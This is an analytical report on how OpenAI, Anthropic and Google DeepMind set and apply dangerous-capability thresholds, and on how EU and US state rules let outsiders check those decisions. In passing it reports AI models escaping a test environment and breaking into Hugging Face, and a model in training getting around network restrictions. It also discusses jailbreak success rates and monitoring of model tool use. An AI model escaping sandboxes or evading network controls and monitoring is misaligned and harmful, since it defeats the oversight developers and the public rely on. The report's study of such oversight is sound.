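Anthropic also combines many benchmark results into a single capability index. Mythos Preview scored well above the long-term trend, and Mythos 5 was above it by a similar amount. Anthropic reasoned that if AI had started to speed up its own development, the gap should have grown. However, the index is too imprecise to show reliably whether it did. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with a 95% interval from 157.3 to 165.4, and Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with an interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If the errors are independent, the true gain could be anything from zero to about three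 times the measured 2.4 points. The errors are probably related, because both models took many of the same tests, so the real range may be narrower. Results from a few more models would make it much clearer whether the trend has changed.

The third source of evidence was Anthropic's internal measures of research speed, most of which it keeps private for competitive reasons. Anthropic said the speed-up was well short of a doubling and came mainly from engineering rather than research judgment. Some of its published figures suggest that judgment is improving too. Gentic.news reports that, in Anthropic's comparisons, its best model chose a better next step in a research session than a person did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

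#### Criticism and outside testing

Mowshowitz complained in July that Anthropic's autonomy tests were "fully saturated", that the company was "going on vibes", and that he saw no sign of it fixing this. Anthropic's decision also rests on transcripts, an index and outside testing, so "vibes" seems too harsh. But Anthropic has not published what result on any of these would have changed its ruling, so the criticism is fair on pre-registration.

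METR also objected that Anthropic's February argument, which covered models up to Opus 4.6, overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself. Anthropic's later rulings address replacing researchers and accelerating research separately, but the evidence on replacement is much more detailed.

METR also tested Mythos 5, using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that a more confident judgment would need more time, tests and information. Anthropic counted this as support for its ruling, but the support is limited because the tests could not rule the capability out.

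METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated research while Anthropic was developing Opus 5.5, and whether using the finished model would do so now. Separating these questions helps account for the delay between research and results. Anthropic reported that outside testing was consistent with its ruling, but METR stressed that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

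### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, and Gemini 2.5 models were the first to reach them, in 2025. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the critical level. In response, it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. In August 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which spends longer reasoning about each problem, had reached an alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

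The public learned about the cybersecurity alert late. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report, which critics regarded as a breach of promises to the US government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025). In May, Google was still promising a detailed technical report once the series became generally available (*Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, 2025). An alert that reaches the public after release can still speed up the developer's preparations, but it gives users and potential victims no advance warning.

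Google DeepMind published a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, its next major model. On cybersecurity, the report focused on how much the model could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack if someone built it into a larger AI system. Cost is a useful measure because it reflects partial help as well as full automation. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google's overview of its Gemini 3 Pro tests was brief and often left out the results. He found Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5 much better, though it had some of the same gaps.

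Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026, also reached the cybersecurity alert threshold but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks technology companies' documents. The model was more capable in cybersecurity than its predecessor, and Google kept its existing mitigations active.

Google's models had therefore been between the alert threshold and the critical level for most of a year. The alert may have worked as intended and given the company plenty of time to prepare. Google may also have set the alert threshold very low, or it may use quite different evidence to decide whether a model has reached the critical level. Google also sharpened its definitions of the critical levels in September 2025, between the Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 results, which makes the two alerts harder to compare.

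Once every new model reaches an alert threshold, the alert no longer shows which of them is closest to the critical level. A second alert threshold, nearer the critical level or on a harder test, would restore some of that information.

### Decisions without a useful test score

Google and Anthropic classify uncertain results differently. Google treats a model that has reached an alert threshold as below the critical level until the company decides otherwise. Anthropic treats a model as over the threshold for known weapons unless there is good evidence otherwise, but it has continued to classify its models as below the thresholds for novel weapons and AI research despite growing doubt. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex resembles Anthropic's approach to known weapons. Google might have issued an alert instead if it had obtained equally unclear results for that model.

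The two companies have also relied on different evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed only one human uplift trial, Anthropic's trial of Opus 4. Such trials remain informative after automated tests have become too easy for a model, because they measure what people achieve with the model. They are also slow, expensive and usually small. Google DeepMind builds on its early-warning tests with a broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. That decision can take safeguards into account as well as capability, so a model with acceptable risk does not necessarily have low capability.

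Anthropic also tries to make some close calls matter less. If it already has the safeguards that a threshold requires, it may spend less effort working out whether a model has crossed that threshold. This makes sense for known weapons, where filters and access controls can stop a user from getting dangerous help whatever the model's exact capability. It works less well for AI research, because Fable 5's filters limit its use in developing rival models but do not slow down Anthropic's own researchers, whose work the threshold measures.

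## What a classification changes about release, and the problems this causes

A model's rating can determine which safeguards the developer must add before release and whether it may keep developing the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attach different duties to their categories, and some categories change very little.

### What each category triggers

A misaligned model, in the table below, is one that acts against its developer's intentions.

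| Category | Before release | During development or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Safeguards against misuse | Security controls |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI High, AI research | No specific safeguard | Security controls |
| OpenAI Critical, all areas | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
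| Anthropic CB-1 | Level 3 filters on dangerous requests | Level 3 protection against theft |
| Google critical capability level | A review of the case for safety | Security measures and, for AI research, the same review before large-scale internal use |

A High rating doesn't block release by itself. OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group, though the board can reverse that decision.

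Anthropic's duties are looser for novel weapons and AI research than for CB-1. In those two areas, it relies more on publishing its risk analysis and its plans for reducing the risks. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds don't restrict release.

### The incentive to land just below a threshold

OpenAI applied its High cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex but not to GPT-5.2-Codex, although the two models scored only 3 points apart on the test that seems to have kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High.

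The obligations can be expensive and can slow research. Once OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it began monitoring all of the model's tool use, as well as its training and evaluation runs. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run a model. It also said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

A developer facing these consequences has a reason to prefer a low score, and it can get one without falsifying anything, by putting less effort into elicitation or choosing the most favourable of several reasonable analyses. Suppose a model's true score is one standard error above the threshold. A single test would put it below the threshold about 16% of the time. If the developer ran five independent versions of the test and reported only the lowest score, the chance would rise to about 58% (1 − 0.84⁵).

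There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this, and the company added safeguards to both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra before it had proof that they were needed. OpenAI can also reuse safeguards, which weakens the incentive for most models. The first High model may require a new monitoring system, while the next may need only a check that the system still works. The incentive should be strongest when a model would be the first to cross a threshold, so outsiders should look hardest at a score just below the threshold in that case.

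OpenAI also starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal ruling. This spreads the work over a longer period and reduces how much the company gains from a favourable score.

### Levels that trigger nothing

GPT-4o's medium rating for persuasion did not affect its release, and OpenAI later dropped the medium level. This simplified the framework and removed a boundary that people could argue about pointlessly.

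But OpenAI still needed a way to describe models just below High. It called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its successor "very capable", which is effectively a medium rating, though OpenAI never defined the phrase. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a lower tier. OpenAI places a model in Tier 1 for cybersecurity if it offers roughly what an attacker could find in public, or gives material help with known methods of attack. Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of High and Critical.

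Instead of dropping the Medium level, OpenAI could have attached a duty to it, such as running a deep dive, publishing the raw scores, or setting a date by which the High safeguards would be ready.

The High threshold for AI research also has little direct effect on release, since the only specific measure it triggers is security controls. OpenAI expects to have made significant progress by this point on the larger safety and security investments needed for the Critical level. The limited effect on release makes sense because much of the danger comes from what OpenAI could build with such a model rather than from what customers could do with it. But customers and the public might notice no change when a model reaches this level.

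### Rules that change as models approach them

OpenAI had no model at Critical when it published version 2 of its framework in April 2025. The framework detailed the security practices that High models needed but included no equivalent list for Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

The update that OpenAI had expected to make before any model reached Critical does not appear to have come before it rated Astra Critical or released it:

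| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Wrote that it "will evolve" the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |
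| 28 September | Was still working on a framework for safety documentation during training |

Unlike the update, which was only an expectation, the halt was a rule, and it is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed it. The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI described what the safeguards for Astra had to achieve. They had to stop malicious users from attacking hardened systems or developing exploits for unknown flaws in them, and detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

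If OpenAI had settled on this standard internally by early August, it could argue that it paused the work that fell short and properly allowed the rest to continue. It could also argue that the rule did not apply until the formal rating on 1 September. But it has not published when it settled on the standard, and it restarted the large training run four days before the rating. Outsiders can see that OpenAI slowed down and added safeguards, but not whether it met its own condition for continuing.

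OpenAI knew less about the necessary safeguards in April 2025 than in August 2026, so detailed rules written in 2025 might have been wrong. But it could have published a provisional standard and revised it. Instead, it wrote the public version when Astra was almost ready for release, when a company has the most to lose from a demanding standard.

#### Whether the halt should have come earlier

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several experts thought this met the Critical threshold, in which case OpenAI should have halted development at that point. One of them, Tyler Johnston, founded the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety commitments.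 He thought a "plain reading" supported that view, but acknowledged that the flaws the models exploited might not cover "all severity levels", as the threshold requires.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently did not apply the rating to the models in the July attack.

OpenAI's broadest halts in 2026 followed incidents rather than ratings. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September, a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). An incident can be a better reason to stop than a test score, because it shows that safeguards failed as well as what the model can do. A framework could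 therefore specify which incidents require a halt and what the developer must fix before resuming.

#### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

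The best argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If its rivals are equally capable and less careful, they will soon release similar models anyway, and the company that paused will have less influence over how the technology develops. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a company be cautious without falling behind.

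But a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close, because a company with a large lead gives up little by stopping. The new condition also adds another threshold that is hard to measure. Anthropic would have to judge how far ahead it was, and it would have a financial reason to conclude that its lead was small.

Companies can still slow down without a pledge. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision the company described as independent of any safety incidents. A voluntary delay may be as useful as a promised one, but people outside the company can't rely on it happening.

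A developer could revise its rules and still keep its commitments meaningful if stricter rules applied immediately and looser ones applied only to models whose training had not yet begun. This would let it correct a bad rule, but not loosen one to exempt a model that was about to violate it. OpenAI's framework has no such restriction.

#### When a rival releases without safeguards

Under one clause, OpenAI may also relax its safeguards without rewriting the framework if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and fewer protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also meet the clause's conditions on openness and overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its August and September announcements about Astra.

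If a rival's model is just as useful to attackers and available to anyone, it may be reasonable for OpenAI to relax strict filters on its own model. Most attackers will use the rival's model, so the filters prevent little harm while still hindering legitimate users.

Other developers can reason in the same way. For example, if the rival blocks 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI and a third company could both go from blocking 95% to blocking 65% and still be more protective than the rival. Each could honestly conclude that it had added little risk, because the rival's model was already available. But if the rival then withdrew its model or fixed its filters, attackers would still have two poorly protected models to use. OpenAI has not committed to restoring its original safeguards if this happens.

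Whenever the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI promises a specific public acknowledgement when it uses the rival-release clause, but not when this risk influences an ordinary decision.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's first High rating for cybersecurity almost immediately caused a dispute about what the rating required. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment, thereby breaking a California law that requires developers to follow their published frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported both sides.

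OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. The model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed that it lacked this ability. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

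The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an older and weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites the system card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards", without mentioning an exception.

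The framework's wording favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy in the column describing the risk that a model might bypass the company's own controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for any large-scale internal deployment of a High model, without making long-range autonomy a condition. OpenAI's reading still has some logic, because there is little point in guarding against something a model cannot do.

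OpenAI could have followed the stricter reading without building a new safeguard. Its framework lists several ways to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. One is to show that the model can't autonomously carry out the tasks needed to cause such harm, and OpenAI could have made that case in a Safeguards Report.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule the capability out, but it exempted the model from the misalignment safeguards because tests had not shown autonomy. If OpenAI had treated doubt the same way in both decisions, it would have had the burden of proof and needed much better evidence for the exemption.

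The Hugging Face attack made the question more urgent. The models involved had reportedly operated independently for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs.

The models in the July attack were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack doesn't show that the older model had the same abilities. But it does suggest that the trigger both sides were arguing about was too narrow. The attack happened during an evaluation, which may not count as "large-scale internal deployment" even on the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI has since required monitoring for every evaluation and reinforcement learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

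### Precautionary labels that stay in place

OpenAI first gave a model a precautionary High rating in biology in July 2025, and the rating soon became routine. By November the company was describing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as rated High "like other recent models", and it used the same phrase for GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

To remove the label from its main models, OpenAI would have to show that one of them cannot give a novice meaningful help. This will probably become harder with each release, because newer models tend to know more. A label first applied because of doubt could therefore become permanent, even if nobody confirms that the first models to receive it were dangerous.

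A permanent label can still serve its main purpose of keeping safeguards in place. OpenAI calls this kind of caution a safety margin, and reusing existing safeguards makes it fairly easy for the company. However, OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

The rating also doesn't show differences between models that share it. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February, so two such models may have quite different protections.

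It would help if OpenAI published separate ratings for the safeguards it applies and the strength of the evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex could have been rated "High safeguards, capability not ruled out". Setting a date to review the evidence would also make a temporary precaution less likely to become permanent by default.

### Small updates that add up

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model it plans to release externally, along with any other new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. One example OpenAI gives is an incremental update with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A fine-tuned or compressed version of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly.

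Suppose the threshold is 60 and a model scores 52 in its last full assessment. Four updates then add 3 points each, which brings the score to 64. If each test has a standard error of 4 points, the standard error of the difference between two versions' scores is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. Each 3-point gain looks like noise, but the total gain of 12 points is about twice the standard error.

For example, if OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a routine update, its 3-point gain on one cybersecurity test would have seemed too small to justify the assessment that led to the High rating.

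Developers can't run months of laboratory studies for every minor update. But OpenAI's automated tests are meant to be practical for frequent releases, so the company could run them on every version and compare the results with those of the last model that had a full assessment. It could also set a maximum time between full assessments, which would help catch improvements that don't come from a model update, such as better software for running the same model.

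### Hard thresholds, graded safeguards and safety cases

A published threshold gives outsiders a specific rule to hold a developer to. In February, the Midas Project pointed to such a rule, and OpenAI had to explain why the rule did not apply. If OpenAI had promised only to take appropriate precautions, there would have been much less to argue about. Employees who want to delay a release can also appeal to a threshold the company has already accepted.

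The main alternative is to increase safeguards gradually as capability rises. OpenAI already does some of this alongside its two levels. Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and only a small group of testers initially had access to it for advanced cybersecurity work.

Measurement errors matter less when safeguards increase gradually with the score. Suppose a developer increases its monitoring budget linearly from zero at a score of 50 to the full amount at 90. A 3-point error would change the budget by 7.5% of the full amount, whereas with a hard threshold the same error could add or remove all of it. A developer would also gain much less by keeping a score just below a particular number.

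Some safeguards don't work well when introduced gradually. If a thief copies a model's weights, improving security later won't undo the theft, so strong protection has to be in place before the model becomes dangerous. Gradual rules are also easier to weaken, because a company could reduce its safeguards slightly with each release and critics would struggle to identify when it broke its promise.

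A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. For Astra, the argument might be that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring catches people who get around the refusals, and that only trusted users can use the most dangerous capabilities. Each claim would need its own evidence.

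OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Suppose that every attempt by an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance of working. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%.

Refusals alone would therefore be a poor defence, and the safety case would depend on whether OpenAI could detect and block the attacker before they made many attempts. A capability rating can't be used to judge this, because it measures what the model can do rather than how well the safeguards work together.

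Safety cases still need thresholds, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's staff already have to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. If monitoring has to catch 95% of attackers and catches 94% in a test, the company faces the same questions about error and judgment as it does with a capability score near a threshold.

A developer also has more control over a safety case than over a fixed threshold, because it chooses the argument as well as the evidence. The Midas Project already complains that companies write the standards others judge them by. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new AI models can behave unexpectedly.

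Combining these approaches seems better than using any one alone. A hard threshold could determine when a developer must produce a safety case and who must accept it before work continues. Above the threshold, the developer could keep strengthening the safeguards as the model improved. Google's critical levels already work partly like this, since reaching one leads to a review of the safety case.

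OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would similarly require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each shared threshold. It builds on an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wants companies to agree in advance on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require. But InfoCom points out that the proposal does not settle how the thresholds would be enforced or what role governments would have.

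## How outsiders can check a threshold decision

The European Union and three US states now have rules on how developers of the most advanced AI models manage severe risks. All four sets of rules cover the frameworks in which developers set out their capability thresholds, but none appears to require developers to choose or publish a test's passing score before running the test. The EU's rules come closest, because developers who follow them must define levels of risk and leave a safety margin for errors in testing.

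### The EU's risk tiers and safety margin

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. Companies can choose to follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to comply with these duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet them, according to a statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute's online copy of the relevant part of the code.

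Under the Code, a developer divides each major risk into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached the highest one. The developer describes the safeguards that each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model that reaches a higher tier than its existing models. It may continue developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risk acceptable after including a safety margin.

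The margin has to take account of weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar tests, improvements to the model after the assessment, and the chance that attackers will get around the safeguards. Suppose a developer thinks that a score of 60 on some test corresponds to a tier. It allows 8 points for chance variation (two standard errors), 5 for better tools that outsiders might build, and 3 for updates before the next assessment. It would then treat a model as having reached the tier at a score of

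60 − 8 − 5 − 3 = 44.

Another developer might allow 4 points for chance variation and nothing else, and set the line at 56. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. A regulator could object that the second developer had ignored elicitation, but would find it harder to argue that the first should have subtracted 20 points instead of 16.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own risk tolerance under the Code but have to define the tiers beforehand, so they cannot adjust that tolerance flexibly before a release. This is mostly right, but a company could see some test scores before it approves its first set of tiers. It must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, but neither deadline depends on when testing starts.

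A developer can also revise the tiers, but it must publish or file a dated new version that explains the change. It must also give an unredacted copy to the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these rules, within five business days.

A tier only describes a capability. The Code doesn't explicitly require the developer to specify which score on which test would place a model in that tier, though a strict regulator could argue that a tier without such a score isn't measurable. If developers included their cut-offs in the framework, the AI Office would have a dated record of them, similar to a clinical trial registry except that only the regulator could read it.

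#### Comparisons with earlier models

Developers sometimes clear a new model by showing that it is no more capable than an older one. The Code allows this if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

The developer must have fully assessed the older model, unless it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. This makes it harder to clear a long series of models by comparing each with the one before, although the exception for minor gains still leaves some room for judgment.

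#### What the regulator sees

Before release, the developer normally sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable, how large a safety margin it used, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasoning. The report must cover all relevant test results, how the developer scored the tests, how it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with any human baselines.

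It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are enough to understand what a test involves but not to check the grading. If an automatic grader misgraded 10% of the answers, the chance that five samples would include at least one grading error is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With 30 samples it would be about 96%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so it could check the grading if it had enough staff.

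The public gets much less information than the AI Office. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office might therefore be able to tell how close a model came to a threshold when readers of the system card can't.

### The US state laws

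California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer could probably comply by describing its process without giving any scores.

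New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending bill, as introduced in January (New York State Senate, 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law*), similarly requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to describe how they define and assess their thresholds.

These developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results by the day they release a model. They must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. The bill allows them to put this information in a system card.

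A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It therefore seems a company could loosen a threshold, release a model under the new rule, and explain the change a few weeks later. Publishing the change before the release would let outsiders object while the decision was still open.

The bill also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer might therefore break the law if it claimed to have set a threshold in advance when its staff had chosen the number after seeing the score, even though it had no duty to pre-register one.

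The penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York, and $1 million per violation in California. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer above the $500 million line. Bad publicity or lost customer trust would probably cost more.

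#### Audits in Illinois

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 but added an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of their reports, and neither California nor New York requires audits.

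According to DLA Piper (2026), auditors get access to all the materials they need but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Since GPT-4o, outsiders have been unable to tell when staff set a threshold, but an auditor could presumably find out by asking for the internal record.

Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes the audit as a check on compliance with the law's framework requirements. An auditor can establish whether a developer followed a fixed decision rule, but has much less to check if the framework leaves the verdict to "holistic judgment". A developer that wants a clean audit therefore has some reason to keep its framework vague.

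Other governments are considering similar arrangements. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill would have the US government license the organisations that audit large developers, and that Virginia has told its officials to study the idea.

### How OpenAI's framework meets these duties

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. It is both the company's framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

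OpenAI's framework has "pre-determined" levels of test performance that indicate when a model may have reached a new tier. OpenAI gives no numbers or dates for these levels, and the final decision depends on all the available evidence. It cites its precautionary classifications as an example of a safety margin but doesn't say how large the margin is.

OpenAI's framework is hard to reconcile with the Code on harmful manipulation. The Code requires measurable tiers for four risks, including this one, but OpenAI publishes none for it and calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses manipulation better than testing before release. The full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may still contain such tiers.

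The other difficulty is in cybersecurity. Tier 3, the highest tier in OpenAI's May version, corresponds to Critical, so Astra presumably reached it in September. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would need to add a fourth, which would require it to describe what a model more dangerous than Astra could do.

The Code requires external evaluations unless the model qualifies for the comparison shortcut or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" input from external experts, but it has used outside testers for all its important cybersecurity decisions in 2026.

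### METR's example of a framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025, last updated in August) shows how a hypothetical developer might follow the Code. METR cautions that the example may not represent its view of an ideal framework.

Some of the example's tiers have numerical thresholds. A model reaches the cybersecurity tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It reaches the AI research tier if it can do the same with realistic machine learning projects, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. Outsiders could argue about who counts as a median expert, but they would know which measurement to ask for. They have no similar guide for deciding how many systems count as "many".

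METR's example for biology builds on precautions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each taken by August 2025 because a model might have reached a dangerous level. Any model that performs about as well as those models on the same kinds of test is presumed to have reached the tier, unless new evidence, such as a laboratory trial with human participants, shows otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the developer and makes the decision fairly easy to check. The tier also depends on three earlier judgments that the companies made under uncertainty.

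To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the hypothetical developer in METR's example compares the model with the tiers, considers how well its safeguards work, and applies a margin for uncertainty. If the risk is too high, the developer stops until it has added safeguards, then repeats the assessment. The example doesn't set the size of the margin, so two developers could follow it and classify the same model differently. Suppose both estimate that a model can handle six-hour hacking challenges, with an interval from 3 to 13 hours. The estimate is below the eight-hour tier, but the top of the interval is well above it, so the classification depends on the margin each developer chooses.

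METR also warns that there is no clear way to convert benchmark scores into estimates of real-world harm. A numerical tier makes it easier to check that a developer applied its rule, but it can't show that the rule was good.

On AI research, the example goes further than the Code. A governance board and an outside organisation must both approve the safety case before the developer uses a model at that tier internally. An outsider could then block internal use in a close case, instead of only commenting on the decision afterwards.

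### What outside evaluators can verify

The Code, as written, gives external evaluators fairly strong rights. They should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning. They should also have enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most tests. METR had half that time with Claude Opus 5.5, and the UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours testing GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards.

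Short tests are especially limiting when the model fails, because better tools or more attempts might have worked.

The Code also protects evaluators who test a model after its release. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and may not normally delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, so a finding about one model could appear after its successor was in use.

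Evaluators must be financially independent of the developer. A testing company that earned most of its income from one developer might not qualify. In a new field with few specialists, it may be hard to find evaluators who are both skilled and independent enough.

Even a skilled evaluator with plenty of time can check only part of a threshold decision. They can repeat a test, read the transcripts and look for better ways to draw out the model's abilities. They need the company's internal records to find out when it chose its cut-off and whether it ran other tests that it didn't report.

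A developer could prove when it set a sensitive threshold without revealing the threshold in advance. Before testing, it would publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, which is a short code calculated from the file. After testing, it would show the plan to the public or to an auditor, who could recalculate the code to confirm that the file was unchanged. The developer would have to be limited to one hash for each set of tests. Otherwise, it could write several plans and reveal the most convenient one.

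Evaluators embedded in a company could also be present both when staff choose a cut-off and when the scores come in, so they could notice a change that a visiting tester would miss. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. How useful these evaluators are will depend on which meetings they can attend, who pays them, and whether they can publish a disagreement.

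### Reviews of published system cards

People without special access can check whether a system card supports its conclusion. Their criticisms have mostly been about missing steps or results, such as Ho and Berg's questions about Claude Opus 4 and Mowshowitz's complaint about Gemini 3 Pro.

When readers found Anthropic's AI research threshold ambiguous, the company reworded it. In its dispute with the Midas Project, OpenAI instead relied on a clarification in the system card. Anthropic's response was more useful to outsiders because it changed the text they would use to judge the next model.

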